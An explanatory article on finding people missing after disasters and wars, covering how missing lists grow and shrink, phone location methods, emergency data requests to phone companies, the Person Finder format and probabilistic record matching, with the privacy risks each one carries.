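# AI systems for locating missing people in disasters and wars, and their privacy costs

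## What does it mean to be missing after a disaster?

After an earthquake, a flood or a battle, thousands of people can lose touch with their families within hours. Some are dead, some are in hospital, and others are safe but have no working phone. Relatives search on foot, through the police and aid organisations, and increasingly with computer systems that locate phones, compare lists of names or recognise faces. These systems use personal data, much of it about people who could not be asked for permission. The most recent large cases are the Venezuelan earthquakes of 24 June 2026 and the Bhotekoshi flood in Nepal of 26 August 2026.

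Being missing is a relation between a seeker, the relative or friend who is looking, and a sought person, who may be alive, dead, detained or unwilling to be found. *Privacy and Missing Persons after Natural Disasters* (Reidenberg, Gellman and colleagues, 2013) defines a missing person as someone out of contact with family and friends because of a natural disaster, whether or not anything else has happened to them. It also avoids separating "missing" from "found", because a database may be unable to show whether everyone who cares about a person has had news. For example, a man who is safe with his wife may still be missing to his brother abroad.

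The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has a mandate under the Geneva Conventions to trace people in war, and it also takes requests from families separated by disaster or migration. According to the ICRC's *Searching for the Missing, Reconnecting Families and Respecting the Dead* (2026), it registered 178,329 new tracing requests in 2025 and found out what had happened to 28,693 people. At the end of the year it was still looking for about 410,000 people, including more than 42,000 who were children when they disappeared.

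### Who is on the list

Many people on a missing list have come to no more harm than others in the disaster but have lost contact with their families. The phone network may be down, an evacuation may have sent relatives to different towns, or a migrant may have lost the phone that held their family's numbers. A phone call is usually enough to restore contact. In 2025, the Red Cross and Red Crescent helped families make nearly 1.5 million phone and video calls, about fifty for each person whose fate the ICRC established.

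An unaccompanied child is separated from both parents and from any other responsible adult. The *Field Handbook on Unaccompanied and Separated Children* (Uppard and Birnbaum, 2017) distinguishes such a child from a separated child, who is apart from both parents or the usual caregiver but may be with another adult relative, and from an orphan, whose parents are both known to be dead. The distinction matters in the first days, when people are quick to assume that a child alone is an orphan. Some of these children are too young to give a surname, and for them, according to the ICRC's *The Need to Know*, a photograph may be the only way to find their families. A wrong match can also hurt these children most, because traffickers and unofficial adopters look for children too.

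Some of the missing are injured people who cannot say who they are. *Simulation study of a low‐tech and reliable identification coding method*, a paper on mass casualties, lists semi-conscious patients, small children, foreigners and the elderly as people who may be unable to give their details at the scene. Hospital staff interviewed for *Caring for trafficked and unidentified patients in the EHR shadows* said that unidentified patients are usually entered in the medical record under a placeholder, either a number or "John Doe" or "Jane Doe". Relatives searching by name may therefore be unable to find them.

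A person can also be missing because their body is in a mortuary and no one has identified it. Relatives who view a body may misidentify it, because death changes a face even when there is no wound. *Identifying terrorist attack victims* reports that some relatives made this mistake after the Paris attacks of November 2015.

When a missing person is being detained, the captors know exactly where the person is, but others need their permission to make contact. In 2025 the ICRC gained access to about 1,500 people who had fled the Sudanese city of El Fasher and were being held by an armed group. Some of them were able to contact their relatives through ICRC staff.

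Some people do not want to be found. Reidenberg and colleagues give the examples of a resident who has kept her address from a violent partner, a political dissident, and a foreign worker who fears losing the right to stay in the country. Hospitals also treat patients who give false names to stay hidden.

One person can belong to several of these groups. After the Haiti earthquake of January 2010, a rescue flight took a 13-year-old boy with a broken leg out of the country without his mother. He was injured, unaccompanied and far away, though he could make contact once someone found him a phone. The person searching and whoever takes the report usually cannot tell which group the missing person is in, because "no word since Tuesday" fits all of them. This matters because a step that helps one group can endanger another. For example, posting photographs of people in a shelter on a public website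 may help parents find their toddler, but it may also help a violent husband find his wife.

### Why the list swells and then shrinks

Most disasters, unlike air crashes, have no passenger list, so the list of missing people starts empty and grows as worried people call. After the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004, Australia's foreign ministry took more than 87,000 calls and listed 14,000 Australians who might have been in the area. Reporting someone missing is easy, and several people may report the same person. Taking a name off the list is harder because someone has to find out that the person is safe and tell whoever keeps the list.

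The fire that destroyed most of Lahaina, on the Hawaiian island of Maui, on 8 August 2023 shows how the count of missing people can change after a disaster. On 21 August the mayor said 850 people were missing, a figure the FBI had compiled from cases known to its Honolulu office, the Red Cross, the police and the emergency agencies (Michigan Public, 2023). Within days the FBI was checking up to 1,100 reports. On 24 August the county published 388 names, limited to entries with a first and last name and a verified contact for the person who had made the report. Within a day, more than 100 of the people named, or their relatives, came forward to say they were safe, according to the Los Angeles Times' *After Maui officials named 388 people unaccounted for in fires* (2023).

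Their stories explain much of the list's growth. One man had moved away from Lahaina three years earlier. A former player knew a soccer coach was on Maui and could not reach him on Facebook, so the coach was listed along with his daughter, who had not been with him. A woman from the other side of the island appeared on the official list after a volunteers' Facebook list had already marked her as found. At least two people on the official list were known to have died, though nobody had yet identified their remains.

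A week later the list still had 385 names. Of the first 388 people, 245 were safe, but the county had added almost as many new names, the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported. Only 30 of the 385 had a formal police report. The list was down to 31 names by 15 September, according to Maui Now's *Maui police revise Lahaina wildfire death toll to 97* (2023), and to 22 a week after that. By then the police chief had restricted it to people with a formal report, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Maui police release list of 22 people reported missing after Lahaina fires* (2023). The steep fall in September was therefore partly due to the rule change, and reading it as a count of people found would overstate the search's success. In February 2024 three people were still missing, according to Axios's *Read: Maui police release report on response to deadly wildfires* (2024).

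Maui Now's *Maui Police Department releases Final After-Action Report on Aug. 8, 2023 wildfires* gives the police's final count of 102 deaths. More than 3,000 people who had been reported missing turned out to be safe, roughly thirty for every death. That ratio can't be assumed for other disasters. Six days after the Venezuelan earthquakes, an unofficial website still listed more than 46,000 people as missing. The figure could include survivors cut off from their relatives, but a Swiss rescue leader quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Why the true death toll of Venezuela's quakes is so hard* (2026) assumed that most of them were dead.

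### Who does the searching

The state has the primary duty to search for missing people, as does every party to the fighting in a war. In practice, several bodies do the work, and they keep separate records.

Police take missing-person reports and lead the identification of the dead. INTERPOL's *Disaster Victim Identification Guide* (2023) tells them to record the injured, the missing and the dead as fast as possible, and assigns one team to collect everything known about each possible victim from when they were alive. Hospitals care for unidentified patients and also receive uninjured children who arrive without a parent. The American Academy of Pediatrics' *Family Reunification Following Disasters* offers hospitals a planning tool for such cases.

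The Family Links Network, the Red Cross and Red Crescent's tracing network, connects the ICRC's Central Tracing Agency with 191 national societies. The national societies decide what to do after a natural disaster in their own country, and the ICRC coordinates in armed conflict. The network mostly uses old methods, such as visiting camps, prisons, hospitals, morgues and cemeteries, and carrying messages by hand where phones do not work. It also runs a website, where the ICRC opened a Haiti section within 24 hours of the earthquake there. Within two weeks, the site held more than 26,000 names.

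Volunteers are often quicker than the authorities. On Maui, where the authorities released little information at first, private citizens compiled a public online list of the missing. Some early entries had only a first name and a description. Companies are involved because they hold the data or write the software. Phone operators, for example, have records of which masts a handset has used. Google took part in the informal group of aid organisations, firms and volunteers for which Reidenberg and colleagues wrote their study.

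### Report, search, confirmation, reunion

Whoever does the work, and with whatever tools, a search has four steps.

The first is a report. A seeker can report someone missing, or a hospital, a shelter or the survivor can report someone found. A registry is a database of these reports. For instance, the American Red Cross lets people list themselves as safe and well so that relatives can look them up.

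Searchers try to link the two sides, and they use three technologies to do it. Phone location data is any record of where a phone is or was, whether from the network, the phone itself or a detector near it. It can narrow the area where rescuers dig, or show that a phone has left the city. Record matching means deciding whether two entries, such as a missing report and a line in a hospital list, describe the same person, even when names are misspelt or birth dates are missing. Face recognition converts a photograph into a face template, a list of numbers that software can compare with the templates of other photographs. In a one-to-many search, the software compares one face with every face in a collection and returns a shortlist of the closest candidates for people to check. Some face in the collection is always the closest, so a shortlist does not by itself show that the missing person is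 in the collection.

Matching can fail in two ways. A false match links records of two different people, so a family may mourn a stranger or a child may be handed over to the wrong family. A missed match leaves two records of the same person unlinked, so a patient may lie unidentified in one hospital while the family asks at another. Software that accepts weaker resemblances will miss fewer matches but make more false ones. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions on the missing* already lists identity matching and algorithms among its search methods, alongside fieldwork and forensic science.

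Because of these errors, a match needs confirmation, which is a separate check using documents, an interview, fingerprints, teeth or DNA. According to *Human identification through forensic skeletal analysis*, INTERPOL's guide to identifying the dead treats fingerprints, dental records and DNA as primary identifiers, any one of which can settle an identity. A personal description or a medical finding is secondary and counts only together with others. For a child, confirmation means checking that the claimed parents are the real parents.

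The search ends in a reunion or the return of remains, though a confirmed match does not oblige anyone to go home. Uppard and Birnbaum call for an assessment of the child's best interests before any reunion, which can lead staff to delay the reunion or decide against it. Adults who are found decide for themselves whether to reunite. The British charity Missing People promises, in *How we trace and find your family member*, not to pass on an address without consent, and lets people who do not want contact send a message back instead.

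### The family's need and the sought person's privacy

Families have a strong claim to learn what happened to a missing relative. Not knowing whether someone is dead leaves people unable to grieve, a condition psychologists call ambiguous loss, and can also block an inheritance or a social benefit. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, gives families a right to know and requires warring parties to search for the missing.

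The missing person also has interests at stake but cannot take part in decisions about the search. Data protection law often relies on consent, but as the Global Disaster Preparedness Center's *Restoring Family Links* points out, tracing services cannot get informed consent from someone they have not yet found. They therefore rely on other legal grounds, such as the public interest or the person's vital interests. A lawful search can still endanger the person. The same guide warns that relatives are sometimes the traffickers, so staff should consider how the person depends on the seeker before they start.

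The ICRC sometimes describes a family's right as knowing a relative's fate and sometimes as knowing their "fate and whereabouts". Telling a family that a sister is alive satisfies the first and reveals little about her, but giving out her shelter's address could endanger her if the wrong person learned it. Registries tend to disclose both at once, because a name on a hospital's list also shows where the person is.

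Data can also reach others outside the family. A bank that learns of someone's losses may call in a loan, and a government may learn that a migrant is present. The usual legal barrier is purpose limitation, the rule that data gathered for one purpose may not be used for another. New Zealand's privacy principles, for example, include this rule. A second protection is the retention period, which limits how long an organisation may keep data. Here the two claims conflict again, since the ICRC still uses files it never destroyed to answer families' questions about the Second World War.

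Protecting the data can also help the search, because people who do not trust the searchers withhold information. On Maui, officials needed DNA from relatives to identify remains, and promised not to put the samples in police databases or use them for anything else. More than two weeks after the fire, only 104 families had given samples. The prosecutor who ran the family assistance centre attributed some of the reluctance to a mistrust of government dating back to the overthrow of the Hawaiian Kingdom in 1893.

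## How can a phone show where someone is?

A missing person's phone may give searchers a place to start when nobody has seen its owner. A mobile phone exchanges radio signals with a network even when its owner is not using it, and those exchanges leave traces of where it was. The record of the last mast it connected to may only place it somewhere in a town, while a detector on a helicopter can bring rescuers to within a few metres of it.

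### Masts and signal timing

The simplest kind of phone location data is the cell the phone last used, which is the area served by one antenna. A mast often has three antennas, each covering a third of the circle around it. The operator logs the cell whenever the phone makes a call, sends a text or uses data, so it can look up the last one after the phone has gone silent. This locates the phone only to within the cell, which may be a few hundred metres across in a city centre and many kilometres across in open country. Phones also don't always use the nearest mast, because a hill may block its signal or its antennas may be busy.

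The time a signal takes can narrow the area. Radio waves travel about 300 metres in a microsecond, and the network measures each phone's delay because it has to make distant phones transmit slightly early. 4G networks correct for the delay in steps equal to about 78 metres of distance, compared with about 550 metres in 2G. One mast gives a distance but no direction, so the phone lies somewhere on a strip that curves around the mast. If the phone is 1 km away and the antenna covers a third of the circle, the strip is about 2.1 km long and 78 metres wide, or 16 hectares. Delays from three masts give three strips that cross near one point. Buildings can still cause errors by reflecting signals, which lengthens their path. Older American rules for locating phones through the network allowed errors of up to 100 metres on two-thirds of emergency calls and up to 300 metres on most of the rest.

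An operator can also request a phone's current position. DLG Learning Center's *A Ping Too Far?*, a commentary on the 2026 American court case *United States v. Thorne*, describes how the operator sends the phone a "ping" and collects its satellite coordinates. This works only if the phone is switched on and within reach of a mast. Otherwise searchers have only the last record, which may be days old.

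### The position a phone sends with an emergency call

A phone can usually work out its own position more accurately than the network can. Outdoors, it compares the arrival times of signals from several satellites. Indoors, it looks up nearby wifi routers in a database of their locations.

Advanced Mobile Location passes this position to the emergency services. According to the European Emergency Number Association's *Advanced Mobile Location*, the phone automatically sends it by text message or over the internet when the owner calls an emergency number. The caller needs no app. All Android phones and iPhones can do this, and by May 2026 more than 30 countries had set up their call centres to receive the data. The European Commission (2024) counted 25 of the EU's 27 member states among them.

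EU Reporter's *Emergency calls to 112 more accuracy of caller location* (2018) puts the error in a caller's location at less than 100 metres. In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets accuracy targets for operators. Its *Wireless E911 Location Accuracy Requirements* (2015) made 50 metres the horizontal benchmark, and a 2020 document with the same title added a vertical benchmark of 3 metres for 80% of indoor calls from phones that can measure height. Three metres is about one storey, so a crew may still start on the wrong floor. Height helps less after a collapse, since what was the fifth floor may now be at street level.

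The area to search grows with the square of the radius. A circle with a radius of 50 metres covers about 7,850 square metres. A circle with a radius of 1 km covers 3.14 million, which is 400 times as much. If a team needs one hour to search the small circle, it needs 400 hours, or nearly 17 days of continuous work, to search the large one.

Advanced Mobile Location works only when someone makes an emergency call, so it sends nothing if the person is unconscious or the phone can't reach a mast. Even when a call from under a collapsed house gets through, the position may be less accurate than usual, because rubble weakens satellite signals and wifi routers go off when the building loses power.

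### Detectors on helicopters and drones

Rescuers can locate a phone without an existing mast by bringing equipment that acts as one. Lifeseeker, made by the Spanish company Centum, imitates a mobile network so that the missing person's phone connects to it, according to AirMed&Rescue's *Lifeseeker* (2025), an article Centum sponsored. A search team can install it in a helicopter in three to five minutes with four cable connections, according to MathWorks' *Turning Everyday Cell Phones into Search-and-Rescue Beacons*. The emergency services supply the details of the missing person's phone, and the team sets the equipment to respond to that phone and filter out the others. As the aircraft moves, the equipment measures the phone's signal from different points, and the team uses these measurements to narrow down its position. Rescuers can also communicate with the person over the link.

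The phone has to be switched on, but it needs no coverage and its owner doesn't have to do anything, according to 50SKYSHADES's *Royal Canadian Air Force expands contract for search and rescue lifesaving technology*. The method can therefore locate people who are unconscious or too confused to make an emergency call.

Unmanned Systems Technology's *Lifeseeker Completes Over 100 Successful SAR Missions in One Year* (2023) describes a German case in which the equipment located an elderly person with dementia within 20 minutes. In another case, rescuers got to within a few metres of a skier's phone in a few minutes and found the skier under an avalanche. These are the maker's own examples, and a count of successful missions is weak evidence of the success rate without the number of failures. Unmanned Systems Technology also published the maker's accuracy figures, which are 5 metres at best and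 "> 30 meters" on average. Read literally, the average is worse than 30 metres, though the company may have meant better than 30 metres.

In the same figures, three-quarters of the missions were in remote or mountainous places, where there may be only one phone for miles around. Finding someone is harder in a city after an earthquake, where thousands of phones are switched on and concrete blocks their signals. The team also needs the phone number of each person it is looking for, which usually has to come from a relative. The Florida State Guard has nevertheless bought the equipment for disaster response as well as ordinary rescue. Its 2026 order includes five units for aircraft and several smaller ones for drones, according to Defense Advancement's *Florida State Guard Selects CENTUM Lifeseeker for SAR*.

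| Source of the position | Typical error | Area of a circle with that radius | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last cell used | Hundreds of metres in a city, kilometres elsewhere | 314 hectares at 1 km | An earlier contact with a mast |
| Timing from several masts | 100 to 300 metres | 3 to 28 hectares | A live phone in range of the masts |
| Advanced Mobile Location | Under 100 metres | Up to 3 hectares | An emergency call |
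| Airborne detector | About 30 metres, 5 at best | About 0.3 hectares | A phone that is on and an aircraft nearby |

Centum sells airborne phone location for surveillance as well as rescue, and Defense Advancement's *Airborne Cellular Phone Location System for Defense, Security & SAR Operations* lists detecting, identifying and registering phones among the system's functions. Operators can filter by a single phone's identity number, by country or by network. A rescue flight may collect data from one phone or from every phone below it, depending on how the crew sets the filter and what it stores.

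### Phones in earthquakes, floods and fires

The clearest disaster rescues by phone involve people who could still use one. After the October 2011 earthquake in Turkey's Van province, Yalçın Akay called a police emergency line from under a collapsed six-storey building and described where he was. Rescuers dug him out, the Anatolian news agency reported. During the 2023 Lahaina fire on Maui, a family of five in a van had no mobile service but reached emergency crews through the iPhone's satellite messaging feature, which sends the phone's position along with the text. A relative published the exchange after their rescue. A position from the network would probably have added little to Akay's description, but position mattered more for the family because they were in a vehicle and the landmarks were burning.

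Neither method would have found a silent person. In the Bhotekoshi flood of August 2026, rescuers in Nepal had to look for people more directly. *Drones helped find people after Nepal floods* (Kafle and Hussain) describes a pilot who helped find people with drones, some of which carried loudspeakers. Searching inside hydropower tunnels was much harder. A phone detector would have struggled there too, because rock blocks phone signals.

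Disasters also destroy the mobile network that most methods depend on. After Hurricane Maria hit Puerto Rico in September 2017, about 95% of the island's mobile sites were out of service. When a typhoon flooded China's Guangxi region in July 2026, drones restored mobile networks, according to China Daily's *Unmanned emergency solutions save lives* (2026). When a phone reconnects this way, its owner can call home and the operator gets an updated location.

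A phone can be located live only while its battery lasts. Most phones last a day or two, and less if they keep scanning for a lost network, but people have survived under rubble for more than a week. Once the battery is empty, pings and airborne detectors can't find the phone, and the only location left is the last cell the network recorded. This is a good reason to ask operators for positions in the first hours, before anyone knows which of the missing are in danger and which are safe but have not called.

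A phone may also be in a different place from its owner. Floodwater carries phones away, and people leave them behind when they run. In one American case, a woman who escaped from a driver who attacked her left her phone in his car, and police later found it in the attic of his house, according to the Court of Appeals of Georgia's *The State v. Gunsby* (2024). If her family had reported her missing that night, her phone's position would have led searchers to her attacker while she was in hospital. Small children often have no phone, and in poor areas several people may share one.

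Phone data may be more useful for shortening the list of missing people than for finding people under rubble. The man on Maui's list who had left Lahaina three years earlier would have been easy to rule out if a recent record had shown his phone in another town. Such a record is weak evidence that he was safe, since someone else could have had the phone, but officials could use it to decide whom to call first.

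### Where crowds went after the Haiti earthquake

Aid agencies also use phone records to study how populations move, rather than to find individuals. After the Haiti earthquake of January 2010, researchers who went on to found the Swedish non-profit Flowminder studied movements using data from Digicel, the country's largest mobile operator. Bengtsson, Lu and colleagues published the results in *PLoS Medicine* in 2011. Digicel supplied the position of the mast each SIM card used when it made a call, but not the subscribers' names. The researchers followed 1.9 million SIM cards from 42 days before the earthquake to 158 days after it. To estimate how many people had moved, they multiplied the number of moving cards by 3.2, the number of people per card in the capital, Port-au-Prince.

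Researchers estimated that 630,000 people who were in Port-au-Prince on the day of the earthquake were no longer there 19 days later. A large United Nations survey later found a similar pattern of destinations. When cholera broke out that October, the team produced movement reports within 12 hours of receiving the data. Such estimates are far more useful than roadside guesses to an agency deciding where to send food or clean water.

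This method can't find a missing person, partly because of how the researchers selected the data. To leave out discarded SIM cards, they kept only those that had made a call both before the earthquake and in the last month of the study. This excluded any phone that went silent under a building on 12 January, so the people whom families were looking for most urgently were the least likely to be counted. The results are also totals for areas, without names.

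The phone records behind those totals reveal much more about each person than a map showing only that 20,000 people moved from one district to another. In a 2013 study of 1.5 million people's phone records, de Montjoye and colleagues found that four points, each a place and an hour, were enough to single out 95% of them. Removing names from the raw records therefore protects people only weakly.

### Getting a position from a phone company

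Relatives and rescuers rarely have access to an operator's records, so the police usually ask for them. American police normally need a warrant. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that obtaining seven days of a person's cell records is a search under the Constitution. A federal statute, 18 U.S.C. 2702(c)(4), makes an exception for emergencies. A company may give records to a government body if it believes "in good faith" that a danger of death or serious physical injury to anyone requires disclosure without delay. Until 2006 the standard was stricter, because the company had to believe this "reasonably" and the danger had to be immediate.

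The exception covers earthquake victims as well as kidnapped children, but it only permits disclosure, so the company can refuse. The company also decides whether there is an emergency, based on what the police tell it. Verizon, one of the largest American operators, requires an officer to certify in writing that someone is in danger, according to its *United States Transparency Report* (2026). AT&T's *Transparency Report* describes a similar certification, without which AT&T requires a warrant for location data. No judge sees the request beforehand. A court may examine it later if prosecutors use the data against someone, but a search for a missing person usually leads to no prosecution, and so to no review.

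Verizon received 35,001 of these emergency requests from police in the first half of 2026, many of them for search and rescue or for missing children and elderly people. AT&T processed 16,176 in the second half of 2025. Verizon's half-yearly total has stayed between about 32,600 and 36,700 since late 2021, while the number of warrants it receives has more than doubled. This suggests that police aren't routinely using emergency requests to avoid getting warrants, at least at Verizon, though the totals don't show how many of the claimed emergencies were real.

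Verizon doesn't publish its refusal rate for emergency requests, but its other figures suggest that the rate is very low. It released nothing in response to about 7% of subpoenas and 14% of warrants and orders, and those cases account for all of the 6% of total demands that it did not meet. Public oversight is also limited. The Attorney General must report to Congress each year on how many accounts the Department of Justice obtained records from under the exception, but the statute doesn't require the same of state and local police, who carry out most searches for missing people.

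### False emergencies and refusals

Because the exception is meant to allow quick action, a convincing lie can be enough to get someone's location. In 2019 the technology news site Motherboard described how a debt collector, John Letcher Edens, posed as a US Marshal to find cars he wanted to repossess. He invented child kidnappings, wrote from a plausible email domain, and received live locations from T-Mobile. Edens had convictions for aggravated stalking and for battery against his wife. He pleaded guilty to six counts of impersonating an officer and got a year in prison. The Daily Beast's *Feds Say Bounty Hunter Matthew Marre Used Suicide Hoax to Con Verizon* reports that investigators believed a bounty hunter had obtained phone data at least 16 times in 2018, sometimes by claiming that his targets were suicidal.

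T-Mobile told Motherboard that a dedicated legal team checks every request and the sender's identity. Checking identity is harder when the sender has a real government account. The FBI's *Easy Access to Information for Conducting Fraudulent Emergency Data Requests* (2024) warned companies that criminals were selling hacked government email accounts, along with instructions for faking such requests. It advised companies to look for doctored signatures, check that the legal citations fit the country the request came from, and contact the agency itself when in doubt. Companies can catch forgeries, as PayPal did when it turned down a forged request about child trafficking that included a case number and a legal code.

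Real officers also lie. In the Georgia case, a detective told T-Mobile that a suspect in two rapes found victims through Craigslist and would "rape again tonight". The trial court found that all four statements in the request were misrepresentations intended to avoid applying for a warrant, and the appeals court upheld its decision to exclude the evidence. Requiring a warrant doesn't rule out abuse either. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Central District of California announced a 12-month sentence for a former Los Angeles deputy who lied to a judge to track the estranged husband of a private client.

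The best-known refusal involved Kelsey Smith, a teenager abducted from a car park in Kansas in 2007. Police asked Verizon for her phone's location, but Verizon did not provide it at once, according to *The Kelsey Smith Act Would Force Cell Providers to Turn Private User*, an analysis by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Nearly four days passed before a subpoena arrived, according to the National Police Association (2026). Police found her body only after that delay.

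The U.S. House of Representatives' *Kelsey Smith Act* (2026), introduced on 2 March, would remove the phone company's choice about whether to share a phone's location with police. An officer would have to assert either that the phone had called emergency services in the past 48 hours or that there was reasonable suspicion it was with someone at risk of death or serious harm. The officer would also need consent from the subscriber or, if the subscriber could not be reached, the next of kin. If nobody had given or refused consent, reasonable efforts to get it would be enough, provided the officer believed that delay could increase the danger. The police would have to keep a record of each request. The act was still a bill in August 2026, when the police association endorsed it. In July, Ford (2026) reported in *Kelsey Smith Act advances in Ohio legislature, targeting faster abduction response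 times* that a separate Ohio bill would allow emergency access to a missing person's phone location without a court order.

Opponents want the company to keep its discretion. Wessler, testifying for the American Civil Liberties Union on an earlier version of the federal bill, asked Congress to leave disclosure voluntary and add safeguards. Companies already grant nearly all emergency requests, so a duty to comply would speed up few searches, although a single delay like the one in Kansas may justify the duty. Discretion did not stop Edens, but it did stop the forgery at PayPal, and a company that must answer "without delay" would have less time to notice the next forgery.

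The bill's consent rule ranks the legal spouse first among next of kin. So if a woman has left a violent husband and the police can't reach her, they would ask him for permission to locate her phone.

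## How are reports of the missing matched to people who have been found?

Many people reported missing already appear in another record, such as a hospital's admissions list, a shelter's register or a relative's online post saying they are safe. Linking the two records would give the family an answer without anyone going out to search, but records of the same person often differ.

### Why two records of one person disagree

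The same person's name can be recorded differently depending on who writes it down. Someone searching for a relative gives the name the family uses, while a nurse writes what she hears. In Spanish, B and V sound alike and H is silent, so "Elvis Hernández" and "Elbis Ernandes" may be the same man. Many Spanish speakers have two surnames, and a hospital may enter both when a friend knows only the first. Names from other scripts vary even more when written in Latin letters. For example, one Arabic name can be spelled Mohammed, Muhammad or Mohamed.

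A date of birth would distinguish people who share a name, but a neighbour who reports a man missing may know only that he is about sixty. Hospital staff who admit an unconscious patient have to guess the patient's age.

Several relatives may also report the same person. After the Venezuelan earthquakes, *Venezuelans hope online posts will bring news of missing after devastating earthquakes* (Janetsky and Hughes, 2026) described a woman in Madrid who was posting photographs of her missing uncle and aunt in the coastal state of La Guaira. Her uncle's daughter and 7-year-old grandson, who were visiting from the United States, were also missing. Relatives in three countries could have reported the same household, each spelling the names or giving the ages differently. About eight million Venezuelans live abroad, according to *Citizens lead relief efforts after major twin quakes in Venezuela*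 (Global Voices, 2026).

Finally, as on Maui, an entry can stay open long after the person is safe. The Colombian newspaper El Espectador, which published a volunteer registry on its page *Desaparecidos tras el terremoto en Venezuela*, asked readers to update their reports once they had news, but nobody can make them do so.

### Google Person Finder and its shared format

When there are several registries, a seeker also has to guess which one to search. More than 25 online forums and survivor lists appeared within three days of the 11 September 2001 attacks, and many more followed Hurricane Katrina in 2005. Katrina volunteers retyped entries from scattered sites into one database. Some of them, including the programmer Ka-Ping Yee, also wrote a common format, the People Finder Interchange Format (PFIF), so that registries could exchange entries automatically.

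Google engineers built Google Person Finder on this format after the Haiti earthquake of 12 January 2010 and opened it three days later. Users chose between "I'm looking for someone" and "I have information about someone". According to Google's help page, the tool takes in data from other registries and searches all of it at once. In Haiti, those registries included lists run by CNN and The New York Times.

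*PFIF 1.4 Specification* (Yee, 2012) describes a format that stores the facts identifying a person separately from news about them. A "person" record holds the name, sex, home town, photograph and similar details. Anyone with news adds a "note" to that record, giving the time, the note's author and one of five statuses: someone is seeking information, the author is the person being sought, or the author believes that person is alive, missing or dead. The note can also state whether its author has personally been in contact with the person.

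The format handles disagreements between records in several ways. It has a field for nicknames, other spellings and transliterations. A birth date can be just a year, and an age can be a range. Anyone who thinks two records describe the same person can add a note that links them, and the note should explain how they know. Each registry decides which links to accept, because the format has no central authority.

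Every record also has an identifier that includes the web domain of the registry where it was first entered. If copies of a record reach another registry by two routes, the software can recognize them as the same record. But if two sisters separately report their father missing, they create two records with different identifiers, which don't show that both records describe the same man. Once somebody has matched the records, PFIF can pass the match from one registry to another.

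Users of Google's Person Finder made the matches themselves. They searched for a name, looked through the results and could ask for an email whenever someone added news. Google did not check the entries. After the Japanese earthquake and tsunami of March 2011, people photographed the name lists on shelter walls and volunteers typed them in. By 4 April the database held more than 600,000 names, though that count doesn't show how many families learned something from the database. The tool failed after the Pakistan floods of 2010 because people in the flooded areas had no internet access.

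Google also opened Person Finder after the Nepal earthquake of 2015 and the Kerala floods of 2018. The tool's help pages and a demonstration version were still online in mid-2026, and Google still offered, in its *Information for responders*, to exchange data in PFIF whenever it launches the tool. Google takes down each disaster's database after some months, so the site is normally empty between disasters. The latest version of PFIF dates from May 2012. Neither the tool nor the format seems to have played much part in the largest search of 2026, after the Venezuelan earthquakes, when the best-known registries were new sites built by volunteers.

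### How likely is a match?

One person can search a list for one name by eye, but comparing a hospital's whole list with tens of thousands of reports takes software. The standard method comes from *A Theory for Record Linkage*, published in 1969 by Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter, statisticians at Canada's national statistics office. It compares two records field by field. For each field, it divides how often records of the same person agree by how often records of different people agree. The higher the result, the more strongly agreement on that field favours a match.

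As an illustration, suppose a registry holds 40,000 reports and exactly one of them is about a particular hospital patient.

| Field | Agrees for the same person | Agrees for strangers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 90% | 0.1% | 900 |
| Birth year | 95% | 2% | 47.5 |
| Town | 80% | 10% | 8 |

Before any comparison, the odds that a particular report is the right one are 1 to 39,999. If the name, birth year and town all agree, the software multiplies those odds by all three ratios:

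(1 ÷ 39,999) × 900 × 47.5 × 8 ≈ 8.55

Odds of 8.55 to 1 correspond to a probability of 8.55 ÷ 9.55, or about 90%. If the birth year is missing, the odds fall to 900 × 8 ÷ 39,999, or 0.18 to 1, a probability of about 15%.

One in a thousand of the other people in the registry shares the patient's name, and one in ten of those also shares the town. About four of them therefore match on both, so the correct report is one of about five candidates. Adding the birth year rules out nearly all of the other four.

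A wrong birth year harms matching more than a missing one. In this example, the years differ 5% of the time for the same person and 98% of the time for strangers, so a difference divides the odds of a match by about 20, and the probability falls from 15% to below 1%. A clerk who has no idea of a patient's age should leave the field blank. Software can also reduce the harm from errors by treating a year that is off by one or two as partial agreement.

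People searching on foot reason in a similar way. The Associated Press article *Months after Venezuela earthquakes, a family refuses to give up search* follows relatives of Andrés Molina, an 18-year-old from La Guaira, who put up flyers with his photograph. One man thought he had seen him at a McDonald's, but the person he described had tattoos, so Molina's aunt knew at once that it was someone else.

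Fellegi and Sunter set two thresholds for how well a pair of records must match. The software links the records if their match score is above the upper threshold and keeps them separate if it is below the lower one, and people check the pairs in between. Fellegi and Sunter proved that, for any chosen rates of false and missed matches, this rule leaves the fewest pairs for people to check.

The 90% result depends on three assumptions. The first is that the patient's name is uncommon, which justifies the ratio of 900. If one person in a hundred on the list has that name, the ratio falls to 90, and agreement on all three fields gives a probability of only 46%. The second is that the fields are independent, so that their ratios can be multiplied. Two brothers, whom a family may lose together, share a surname and a town, so the method overestimates the probability that their records belong to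 the same person. The third is that the patient is in the registry. If there is only an even chance of that, the probability falls from 90% to 81%.

Searching large lists produces many false matches, even when a false match between any two records is unlikely. Comparing 2,000 hospital patients with 40,000 reports means checking 80 million pairs. At the rates in the table, about 160 of those pairs would agree on name, birth year and town despite describing different people. Each could send a family to the wrong patient, so a match still needs confirmation.

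### What newer software and language models change

The UK Ministry of Justice publishes a free program, Splink, that applies the Fellegi–Sunter method, which once took a statistics office to run. It can link a million records on a laptop in about a minute. It estimates the agreement rates from the data and can give rare names more weight than common ones. To save time, it compares only pairs of records that match on a chosen field, such as the surname or its first letters. If that field is wrong in one record, the program skips the pair, so users run several rules that use different fields.

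Language models can judge pairs that a fixed rule handles badly. In *Entity Matching using Large Language Models* (2025), Ralph Peeters, Aaron Steiner and Christian Bizer asked models whether two product listings or publication records described the same thing. With few or no examples, the best models did about as well as older software trained on thousands of labelled pairs, and better on items unlike those the software was trained on. The newest models in the study were of GPT-4's generation, and current ones are much stronger.

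This evidence only partly applies to missing people. Model numbers and titles help tell products and publications apart, but two cousins may have nearly identical records. The advantage should be greatest with untidy text. A model may link "Pancho" to Francisco, the name it usually stands for, and it can extract an age and a street from a neighbour's hurried message. It can also read photographed lists, which volunteers in Japan had to type out by hand.

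But a model cannot supply a birth year that neither record contains. With only a name and a town, about four strangers fit the patient in the example as well as the right person does, however accurately the model interprets the records. The next step is to ask the seeker for another detail, which software could do by text message as soon as a possible match turns up.

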